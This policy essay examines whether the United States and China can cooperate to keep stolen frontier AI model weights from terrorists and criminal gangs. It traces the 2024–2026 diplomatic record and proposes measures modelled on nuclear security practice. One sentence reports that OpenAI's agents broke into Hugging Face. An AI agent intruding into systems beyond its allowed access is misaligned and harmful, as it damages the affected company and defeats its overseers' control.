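Investigators would find it much harder to trace a stolen model to its source than to identify the group that used it. Nuclear material carries traces of the reactor or plant that made it. From a file of weights, investigators can tell who developed the model but usually not who lost it, because the developer's copy, a partner's copy and a spy agency's copy are identical. The suspects would include the company's employees, its customers, its cloud provider and any state that had stolen a copy. The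 attackers might also have deleted the model or used an open one, and investigators might never learn that AI had played a part.

An attack that uses stolen tools can be easier to trace than the leak that made it possible. After the NSA's hacking tools leaked, they were used in two big attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. Washington publicly blamed a state for each within eight months, but the Shadow Brokers, who leaked the tools, are still unidentified after ten years. A biological attack might be harder still to trace. After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name a suspect, an army scientist who had just killed himself.

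A government is therefore less likely to be caught passing on a model than a bomb, and a country attacked with the model would find it harder to justify a war over a copied file. States still have good reasons not to arm terrorists, and so far none is known to have given them a frontier model. But fear of retaliation does little to make a government guard a copy that it has stolen and denies having. Protecting that copy requires better security, and helping a rival improve its security raises the same problems as before.

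### The 2015 agreement on hacking

The United States and China have already made one agreement about digital theft. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for the commercial advantage of its companies, or knowingly support such theft. They also agreed to help each other investigate cybercrime and to set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers.

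Shared fear played a small part in China's 2015 promise not to steal trade secrets through hacking. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014 and was preparing sanctions on Chinese companies shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. China wanted to avoid the sanctions, and the promise required it to give up little at first.

The agreement seems to have had some effect. The American security company FireEye counted about 60 network intrusions by Chinese groups in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. But most of the decline came before the agreement, and FireEye also credited the American charges and Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken its promise. The two governments held three rounds of talks on cybercrime under Obama and one round of replacement talks under President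 Trump, in October 2017. RAND researchers still thought in 2025 that public accords and private understandings could change how China behaves in cyberspace.

The two governments could agree because neither gave up ordinary espionage. That summer the United States had discovered that hackers, apparently Chinese, had taken the records of more than 21 million people from the agency that manages federal employees. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, said that Americans would not have hesitated to do the same. The agreement didn't forbid such a theft, and it is unclear whether it would have protected model weights. A frontier model is a trade secret, but it also interests intelligence agencies, which could say they had stolen it for national security.

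China later announced that criminals had stolen the personnel records, and it reportedly arrested some people. American officials could not confirm that those arrested were the thieves. An agreement against non-state actors gives a government the same excuse, because it can call its own hackers criminals and offer to help find them.

### Ransomware and the war in Ukraine

Russia and the United States came closer to joint action against criminals in 2021. In June, weeks after the DarkSide gang's attack on an American fuel pipeline, President Biden met President Putin in Geneva and gave him a list of 16 kinds of essential services that hackers should leave alone. The two agreed that experts should discuss the problem. In July another Russian-speaking gang, REvil, used a flaw in Kaseya's software to lock the files of up to 1,500 businesses.

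American officials passed the names of suspects to Moscow. On 14 January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had raided the homes of 14 REvil members at Washington's request. It seized 426 million roubles, 20 expensive cars, and dollars and euros worth more than a million dollars. An American official said that one of the men arrested was responsible for the pipeline attack.

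At the time of the REvil arrests, some 100,000 Russian soldiers were near the Ukrainian border, and hackers attacked Ukrainian government websites the same day. Russia invaded six weeks later. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the channel for talks. Without American evidence, Russian prosecutors pursued the REvil suspects mainly for fraud with stolen bank cards. In October 2024 a court sentenced four of them to prison terms of four and a half to six years. Four more pleaded guilty in 2025, and the judge released them because of the time they had already spent in custody.

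The case fits the condition at the start of this section. The arrests did Russia little harm and revealed no secrets, so the right-hand side of the condition was small. But Russia's expected loss was small too, because the gangs mostly avoided Russian victims. Russia was apparently doing the United States a favour in the hope of getting something in return, and it lost that hope once the two were in open conflict over Ukraine.

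Russia might have a stronger reason of its own to cooperate if stolen weights could help terrorists cause a pandemic. But if Russian gangs obtained models that were good at hacking, Russia's incentives would be much the same as in 2021.

### Whose terrorists?

Rivals can share a fear of terrorism and still disagree about who the terrorists are. United Nations negotiators have worked on a comprehensive convention against terrorism for more than 25 years without agreeing on a definition. The United States lists Hamas and Hezbollah as terrorist organisations, but China and Russia do not. In 2022 Russia's financial monitoring agency put the American company Meta on its list of terrorists and extremists.

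China's main concern has been Uighur separatists, especially the East Turkestan Islamic Movement. In 2002, when Washington wanted Chinese support after the 11 September attacks, it put the group on a terrorist list and let Chinese officials question Uighur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. But it sent the 22 Uighurs it held there to countries such as Albania and Palau when it released them, because it feared that China would mistreat them. In 2020 Beijing objected angrily when Washington removed the movement from one of its lists and said there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed.

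Disputes over who counts as a terrorist would affect cooperation on AI. If China reported that Uighur activists abroad had obtained a dangerous model, American officials would wonder whether it only wanted help finding its critics. They would have the same doubt about a Russian warning about Ukrainian hackers. Governments could avoid having to define terrorism by naming the groups they mean, as the Security Council does in its sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State, which the United States, China and Russia all accept. But that list does not include ransomware gangs, which are more likely to steal a model than the groups on it.

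## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed on three things about AI that both had put in writing: humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two governments should hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and they should have a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. None of the agreed passages mentions stolen models, terrorists or criminals, although the US Treasury Secretary had named "nonstate actors" as the concern in May.

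The rest of the record consists of remarks by officials, and the other side has not always confirmed them.

### Geneva, May 2024

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should talk about the dangers of AI. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Los Angeles Times, which interviewed four people who attended, reports that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes. The Chinese officials dismissed the Americans' worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to American export controls, which Beijing saw as an attempt to hold China back.

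The public accounts of the exchange were more polite. Chinese state radio, in a report carried by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, called it thorough, professional and constructive, but said China had objected to American restrictions on its AI sector. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The two governments issued no joint statement, and the Biden administration never held a second round.

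Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a technology "as being a trap". He also thinks they worried less about losing control of AI because Chinese companies were mostly applying it in industry, while American ones were racing to build a system that could match people at any intellectual task. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that explanation. He says that China trails because it lacks computing power, and that its researchers follow American work closely.

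If Remler is right, the Chinese side understood the danger and still preferred to talk about chips. Either way, Beijing had little reason to treat AI safety as a separate subject while Washington was restricting China's supply of chips. In Geneva the two sides apparently argued about runaway AI, export controls and China's own conduct, and there is little sign that anyone discussed terrorists with a stolen model.

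### Lima, November 2024

Biden and Xi did reach an agreement six months later, at their last meeting, in Lima. The White House said both leaders had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The White House added that both saw a need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

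The published wording of the agreement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, and would allow an AI system to analyse radar data or advise the person deciding. This is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of the agreement as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The agreement has no means of checking compliance. Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make the decision, so the promise probably required little change from either.

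Sullivan valued it as "a breaking of the seal" because it showed the two countries could agree on something about AI. Earlier that year, each country had supported the other's UN General Assembly resolution on AI, though neither is binding. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but says they didn't seem particularly interested.

### From Busan to Mythos

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025 and agreed to a truce in their trade war. According to the Chinese account, Xi named AI, infectious diseases and telephone fraud among the subjects on which the two countries could cooperate.

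Little came of this at first. In December, Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed the results of the Busan meeting by video with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) reports that they talked about trade and mentions no plan for AI talks. Meanwhile, the chipmaker Nvidia was lobbying Washington to let it sell China more powerful AI chips.

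Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 changed the American position. Before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May, officials from the two countries quietly discussed reviving the idea of an emergency channel for AI. American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted the discussions. A senior official said the form of the channel was "yet to be determined".

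The alarm in China seems to have been partly about falling behind. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", and some leaders of Chinese laboratories doubted they would ever catch up. A government can react to that fear by seeking limits on such models or by trying harder to build one.

Support in Washington was also thin. Just before the visit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said almost no American policymakers favoured formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Remler warned that China might claim to be behind to win concessions. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that earlier agreements, including those from the cybersecurity talks under Obama, put American companies at a disadvantage.

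### A protocol and a dialogue

Bessent's promise of a protocol to keep AI models from "nonstate actors" resulted from this visit. It is the clearest statement by a senior official of either country that the two countries would work together for this purpose.

In a less specific statement a few days later, Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on improving the governance of AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The newspaper added that both countries were worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs. This fits what Bessent had said, but it is the newspaper's own description of their concerns, not a Chinese commitment.

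To agree on a protocol, officials would have to decide which models it covers, what protection a company must give them, and what each government owes the other when a company fails to provide it. A dialogue can postpone those decisions. Neither government appears to have published such a protocol.

Some specialists were sceptical from the start. In DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology, and the editors called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

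The AI talks took another four months to arrange. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the two sides would meet before Xi's trip to Washington to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions between the two countries.

### Talks led by trade officials

The meeting took place in the United States on the weekend before the Washington summit, as part of an eighth round of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng led it, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

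Bessent focused on setting up a channel for each government to warn the other of a serious AI incident, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Notification is a more modest aim than the May protocol. It deals with incidents after they happen, whereas keeping models from terrorists means preventing theft.

The choice of negotiators also affects what the talks can achieve. Diplomats and White House national security staff had represented the United States in Geneva. In the nuclear programmes of the 1990s, defence officials and weapons scientists did much of the work, and they could recognise a badly guarded building. A finance minister and a vice premier in charge of trade have the authority to make a deal, but they would need others to judge whether a laboratory can keep out a criminal gang.

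Washington and Beijing can also trade concessions on AI for concessions on tariffs or chips. That makes agreement easier, because each side has something the other wants, but it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

### The two Washington texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before the visit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same way. Xi said at the White House that people must always keep AI under control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

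The two governments then published separate lists of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
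| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Terrorists, criminals or theft of models | Nothing in the passage on AI | Nothing in the item on AI |

The texts match closely, which is good evidence that the negotiators agreed on the wording. The most visible difference is in what they call the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese government kept writing "AI".

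"By November" is looser than "in November". The Korea Times read the American phrase as referring to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that month, so the White House could consider the promise kept even if the experts never met.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. A stolen model could count, as could an AI agent breaking into another company's computers or an outage at a power station. Each government can decide for itself what counts, and a government that has just lost a model has good reasons not to report it.

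Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, the line set up between Washington and Moscow in 1963. That line was meant for crises that both governments already knew about, but a theft of model weights may have been noticed only by the company that suffered it, or not at all. A line also fails if one side refuses to answer, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart called in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

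The agreed passage is three sentences long in both versions. It has none of the detail of the 1992 umbrella agreement between the United States and Russia, and is at best a first step toward a similar one.

The Chinese list does include practical cooperation against criminals, but it concerns drugs. Xinhua reports that Chinese and American police and counter-narcotics agencies had recently worked together on several cases and caught dozens of suspects. So the two governments can share information about people both regard as criminals. But this cooperation has also depended on politics. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, along with other talks, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan.

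The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), published after the May summit, described a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The added word, "respect", suits China's view of how such cooperation should work. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, had asked Washington for similar terms in 2015.

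### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose. He said it should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of them. But he said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The newspaper's report of the speech has nothing about terrorists or stolen models.

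Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In the Chinese account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) adds that he wanted to deepen cooperation on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. As in September, the passages on crime and AI were separate.

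The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had made a more specific agreement that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he called this one of the trip's main achievements.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much a person must do, because someone who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds has little control over the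 decision.

Trump made a broader announcement on the same day, telling reporters that superintelligence "may be too super", so he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. He was under some pressure at home, where a growing number of technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

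Trump and Xi also held their first three-way meeting with President Putin during the Shenzhen summit. According to KJZZ, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia is therefore not part of any of the AI agreements, although many of the gangs that might use a stolen model operate there.

### What became of the May aim

The texts Washington and Beijing have agreed on do not include the aim of keeping AI models from non-state actors. An American minister stated that aim in May, and Beijing confirmed a dialogue that month. In September the two governments agreed to discuss "risks and benefits" and to report incidents. In November they discussed safety risks, human control and military decisions.

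They did not reject the aim either. A theft by criminals could fall under "risks" or "incidents", and the longer Chinese account of the September summit included a promise to jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. Trump's guardrails could include security for model weights. But the wording is vague enough for each side to decide whether it covers theft, so neither can rely on it.

One plausible reason for the change is that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which gave officials a recent example of an AI incident in which nobody had stolen a model. Another is that accidents are easier to discuss with a rival, because a warning about a malfunction doesn't accuse the other side of anything. A discussion of stolen weights soon raises the question of who is most likely to steal them, and American officials would name China.

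The May aim would also affect open-weight models. If the two governments were serious about keeping dangerous models from terrorists, they would have to decide which models companies may publish. Neither had settled that question at home, and both see advantages in open models.

The principle of human control suits both governments better than the protocol on non-state actors. Xi has supported it for years, it repeats part of what the two countries agreed in Lima, and Trump can accept it without limiting what American companies build. That may be why it has lasted through two American administrations, while the protocol has made no progress since Bessent last addressed it.

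### How Chinese documents describe the danger

Beijing raised the danger of terrorists misusing AI before Bessent did. In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that called on all countries to work together against the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal organisations.

A national cybersecurity standards committee published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. It warned that AI could make it much easier for people without expert training to design, produce and use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that it could help attackers find and exploit software flaws automatically. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that extremist groups and terrorists might use AI to gain knowledge of such weapons. The framework, now at version 3.0, is guidance for Chinese companies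 and officials and doesn't commit China to anything abroad.

China's commerce ministry cited the same danger as one reason for its draft export rules of October 2026. The danger therefore appears in Chinese principles, technical guidance and draft trade rules, but not in the texts agreed with Washington.

This is fairly good evidence that Chinese officials take the danger seriously, because they didn't need to please the United States when writing guidance for their own companies. It is weaker evidence that they want to deal with the danger jointly. When asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue was enough to govern AI worldwide, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel. He also welcomed talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

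In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports, though he also called for care because the technology had "some bad elements". Even so, he promised joint guardrails only days later. He apparently objects to rules made by international bodies but is willing to make a deal with Xi. A deal between the two countries alone would not give the United Nations the larger role Beijing wants, and the United States would resist an agreement made through the UN.

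### Restrictions and accusations

While the two governments were arranging to talk, Washington was limiting what China could get. In an April 2026 memo, the White House's science office accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to the Los Angeles Times, the memo warned that distillation strips away security measures, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing it.

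That complaint mixes rivalry with a real safety concern. A distilled model that keeps some of the original's abilities but loses its safeguards would be more useful to a criminal, especially if its developer published the weights. But American companies also lose customers to cheap imitations, so they would object to distillation even if every copy were safe.

In June an American order restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. A Chinese request for access to Mythos also failed. On 8 September, less than two weeks before the first round of AI talks, six Chinese companies faced a new accusation of distilling American models, which Beijing denied.

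The failed request illustrates the difficulty. Access would have helped Chinese organisations repair their own software, some of which is also used in other countries. But a model that finds flaws to fix can also find flaws to exploit, and American officials could not have known which the Chinese government would use it for. To avoid helping a rival, they left both countries somewhat more exposed to flaws in shared software.

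The restrictions are mostly a poor defence against non-state actors. Limiting who may use a hosted model does nothing to protect its files from an intruder or a bribed employee. Export controls on chips may keep some computers away from criminals, but they mainly target Chinese companies.

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips again. The new rules also cover remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power in a data centre abroad instead of buying the chips. If data centres have to check who their customers are, the rules might also make it harder for a gang to rent servers to run a stolen model. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

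After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling it no chips at all, according to KJZZ. Bessent said the American lead in AI was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In May, he had presented criminals with powerful AI as a problem for the two governments to solve together, but he was now using the same danger as an argument for staying ahead of China.

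### The November session and Miami

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next session and were preparing it within their trade talks. On 24 November, a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the meeting as planned. Abiri suggested that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system, which is close to what Bessent had said he expected.

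It is unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th, or who attended. Neither government is known to have announced any outcome of a meeting, what counts as an incident, or which offices would answer the channel.

Military contacts have been easier to follow. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and naval officers held safety talks in Shanghai later that month. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) also reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries. The plan could set a timetable for the incident channel, but there is no public sign yet that it will.

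Tensions rose on 30 November, when three American departments warned companies that new Chinese regulations could put their property and staff at risk. The next day China's commerce ministry called the warning slander. It complained that American limits on chips and remote computing were meant to suppress Chinese AI, and urged Washington to return to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", according to the Hong Kong news site HK01.

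Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. They will also have urgent trade disputes to deal with. Sky News Arabia, citing the Financial Times, reports that the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and that Washington accuses Beijing of breaking its promise to ease supplies of rare earths, metals needed for many electronic products. If the truce fails, the officials who would have to keep the AI dialogue going will also be fighting over tariffs.

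## What could rival powers do together without strengthening each other?

Experts acting unofficially have done most of the detailed thinking about what the two countries could do together. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing began the Track II dialogue that Chan takes part in. By June 2026 it had met 14 times and produced three reports on AI terminology (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*).

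### Proposals from the unofficial talks

Chan suggested three measures in January 2026. The two countries could agree on guidelines for what their models should refuse to do in cyber, chemical and biological matters, so that a terrorist couldn't pick the less strict country's models. They could share information about people who had tried to misuse AI, including their behaviour and likely aims. And they could set up emergency channels, partly because a group might attack one country and make it look like the other was responsible.

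His guidelines would do little once a model is stolen, because the thief can remove its refusals. The other two measures apply to stolen models as well.

Qi Haotian of Peking University replied that such cooperation is feasible under three conditions. It should deal with specific dangers and leave political values aside. It should be "incremental and modular", built from small steps that test whether the other side keeps its word. It should not hold back ordinary uses of AI, especially in poorer countries. A modular design would have helped the Nunn-Lugar programme, because every Pentagon project in Russia depended on one umbrella agreement that Moscow could let lapse.

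In February 2026 CISS discussed the subject again in Munich with Brookings and a Swiss mediation group. *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports that European and American experts at events around the conference shared the concern about non-state actors. CISS then published six essays by Chinese scholars as *Misuse of Advanced AI by Non-State Actors* (2026).

The essays are mainly about the misuse of open or hosted models. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, lists "model theft", meaning unauthorised access to a model's weights or design, as one of nine ways to abuse AI. But most of the Chinese measures he describes concern who may use models and what the models produce, such as identity checks and labels on AI-generated content.

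The most far-reaching proposal comes from an essay by Sun Chenghao, a fellow at CISS. He wants several countries to jointly control exports of highly capable models and key equipment, and cloud companies to check the background of customers who train large models. Sun admits that existing export controls mostly serve the competition over technology, but thinks they still help keep capable models from unidentified users. Seven months after the essay, two Chinese ministries proposed export licences for the weights of large models. CISS does research for the foreign ministry, so its scholars would probably not publish ideas that Beijing found absurd, but the essay doesn't prove what officials were planning.

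In April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and other leading AI researchers signed a statement in London asking governments to work together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that groups with limited skills could have some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, according to Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute of one of the signatories.

### Seven measures

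The table lists seven possible measures, roughly from the least to the most demanding.

| Measure | What the rival learns | Who gains most | Nearest nuclear practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a theft or leak | That a company's defences failed | The country that did not build the model | The US-Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents |
| Information on suspects | Some of what police and spies know, and perhaps how | The country the suspects mean to attack | Warnings about terrorist plots, such as the CIA's to Russia in 2017 |
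| Parallel security standards | Almost nothing | The companies that adopt them | "House gifts" at the nuclear security summits |
| Published security methods | How good defences work in general | Companies with weak security | The IAEA's published advice on guarding nuclear material |
| Joint action against sellers and hosts | The state of a live investigation | Likely victims in both countries | The removal of uranium from Nigeria |
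| Tracking of advanced chips | Where the computing power is | The United States, whose companies design most of the chips | Licences and inspections for enriched uranium |
| A Security Council resolution | What each state chooses to report | States threatened by gangs in countries with weak laws | Resolution 1540 |

### Warnings and names

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off one of their nuclear weapons. Since 1995 governments have reported lost and stolen nuclear material to an IAEA database. They have voluntarily reported more than 4,000 incidents, and the details stay among governments. States will apparently admit to embarrassing losses if others do the same and the details aren't made public.

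A notice about stolen weights would be useful only if the other country could act on it. That country could tell its hospitals, banks and power companies to install overdue software updates. It could also search for the stolen copy with a file fingerprint, a short number calculated from a file's contents. A cloud company can use the fingerprint to check whether the same file is on its servers, but it can't reconstruct the model from the number. The check fails if the thief has altered the file.

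The American government has some experience with such warnings. The NSA told Microsoft about the flaw that WannaCry later used, which let the company fix it before the Shadow Brokers published the tool that exploited it.

Information on suspects is more sensitive because it can show how an agency obtained it. Sun writes that the major powers have valuable intelligence on terrorists but hold it back for fear of leaks. The two governments could begin by sharing facts that reveal little about intelligence sources, such as the payment details behind a banned account. Since 2001 they have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases that covers evidence, but they have no extradition treaty.

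Companies might exchange some of this more easily than governments. Li describes Chinese industry standards, still in preparation, for sharing information about attacks on AI systems, including model theft. If American companies could read the same format, a Chinese company could send them the traces an intruder left without revealing what the intruder took.

Sharing names works best for ransomware gangs and others whom both governments consider criminals. Li defines non-state actors broadly, to include companies, universities and non-governmental organisations as well as terrorists and loose groups of hackers. An American official could not accept that definition for such an exchange, because Beijing might use it to ask about human rights groups.

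### Standards at home

Parallel standards need the least trust. The United States could require its laboratories to reach SL3, the level on RAND's scale meant to stop criminal gangs, and China could require the same of its companies with closed models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom MacCarthy and Schonander cite, calls such measures "parallel". Each side takes them in its own interest, without waiting for a concession.

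China already has some of the standards and reporting practices that cooperation could use. By June 2025 it had 57 national and industry standards on AI safety, according to Li. That July, 18 Chinese companies disclosed 43 examples of how they manage risks, including some on infrastructure security. The companies wrote these disclosures themselves, however, and American companies' security claims are mostly self-reported too.

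Neither government could check whether the other was meeting its security standard without inspections. But each benefits from guarding its own model weights whatever the other does, so it has less reason to cheat than in arms control. The two sides could also let domestic auditors publish only whether a laboratory had passed. American designs for instruments at the Mayak nuclear store were likewise meant to show only a pass or fail.

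### Methods that anyone can read

The IAEA has published recommendations for guarding nuclear material since the 1970s, and any government can use them. AI security is starting to have similar shared guidance. For example, Chinese and American companies can both download RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights. In an essay for CISS, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University proposes an international pool to which countries would voluntarily contribute safety technology that isn't sensitive.

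Publishing security methods helps badly protected laboratories most, because well-protected ones already know most of what would be published. It may also show attackers what defenses they face, but a method that stops working once they have read about it was probably a poor one. Computer security specialists usually assume that attackers know how a system works, so they design it so that its safety depends on a secret key rather than a secret design.

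*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) examines which research topics rivals can share safely, based on whether joint work would advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. Two areas did well on these criteria: verification (ways to check claims about an AI system) and shared protocols (agreed procedures).

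A procedure for reporting stolen weights fits the second area, since the two governments can write it without mentioning any particular model. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon contains questions, and sometimes answers, that no government wants to circulate. Bessent nevertheless expected the two sides to discuss testing, according to The Straits Times. They could still compare how they run such tests, who grades them and how they decide that a model has failed, without sharing the questions.

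### Locks for a rival's warheads

Nuclear weapon locks, which Americans call permissive action links, are probably the best historical test of whether a country can share protective technology with a rival. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons assigned to NATO in Europe because he worried that an ally or a rogue officer might use one of the weapons.

That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan. The Soviet Union could learn from it that the United States had a way to prevent unauthorised use, and could copy the idea. American officials wanted this because a missile fired by a disobedient Soviet officer would kill as many Americans as one fired on orders. The Soviet Union did install its own locks, though it's hard to say whether the speech influenced that decision.

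France got more help. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American scientists had secretly advised the French nuclear programme since the early 1970s. American law limited what they could hand over, so they used what they called negative guidance, in which French scientists explained their plans and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. This reportedly helped French work on weapon locks. In December 1994 Washington signed an agreement with Russia to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

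Washington refused to give China similar help. Accounts differ about when China asked and why it was refused, and they may describe two separate refusals. Hecker says that China asked in the early 1980s and that the Energy Department cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration withheld the technology in the early 1990s because sharing it might reveal too much about American weapons.

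The worry about revealing weapon design is a more convincing reason than the treaty. The treaty forbids its nuclear members to give anyone a nuclear weapon, but it forbids them to help a country make one only if that country has none, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. A modern lock sits deep inside the weapon so that a thief can't bypass it, and explaining how the lock works means revealing some of the design around it. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, thought the secrecy was nonsense and told the newspaper that every nuclear power, including China, should get such help.

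So the United States published the idea, gave hints to an ally and refused a rival the details. AI laboratories could make similar distinctions. The rule that two people must approve every copy of the weights is an idea they could publish without harming anyone. Negative guidance might also work. A Chinese company would describe a planned defence, and an American expert would say only that it has a serious gap. The software and hardware that protect a particular American laboratory would stay secret.

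Encryption is a fairly close equivalent of a lock on a warhead. A company can keep its weights encrypted except inside the chips that run the model, and some AI chips already support this. A thief who copies the encrypted file without the key cannot use it. But unlike a warhead lock, encryption in a Chinese laboratory would also keep out American spies, which gives the United States a reason to withhold help.

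### Servers, chips and the Security Council

Police from different countries already work together to take down criminal servers. In February 2024, agencies from ten countries took down 34 servers belonging to the LockBit ransomware gang. The gang had a new website running within days, but it had lost much of its reputation among criminals. Neither China nor Russia took part. An operation by two rival powers against people who sell or host stolen weights would work much the same way, with each government acting on its own territory and both asking other countries to help.

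Unlike ransomware, though, stolen weights are something the police's own government might want. If Chinese police seize a server that holds Claude Mythos, the Chinese state has Mythos. The US government would be just as tempted to keep a closed Chinese model. The aircraft that collected Nigeria's uranium left none behind, but weights can be copied. Even if police from a neutral country erased the disks while observers from both powers watched, nobody could be certain that the police hadn't already made a copy.

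Tracking the locations and owners of chips, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, would make it harder for a gang to assemble the computers it needs. But the United States would use the same system to enforce its export controls against China. In July 2025, after American legislators had proposed location checks, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold there. Nvidia denied there were any. Beijing would be very unlikely to agree to let American chips send any data from Chinese data centres.

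Sun's proposal to check cloud customers looks more practical, because each government could apply it at home and keep the customers' names to itself. It would also fit the problem better, because a gang that needs one server for a month is more likely to rent it than to smuggle it.
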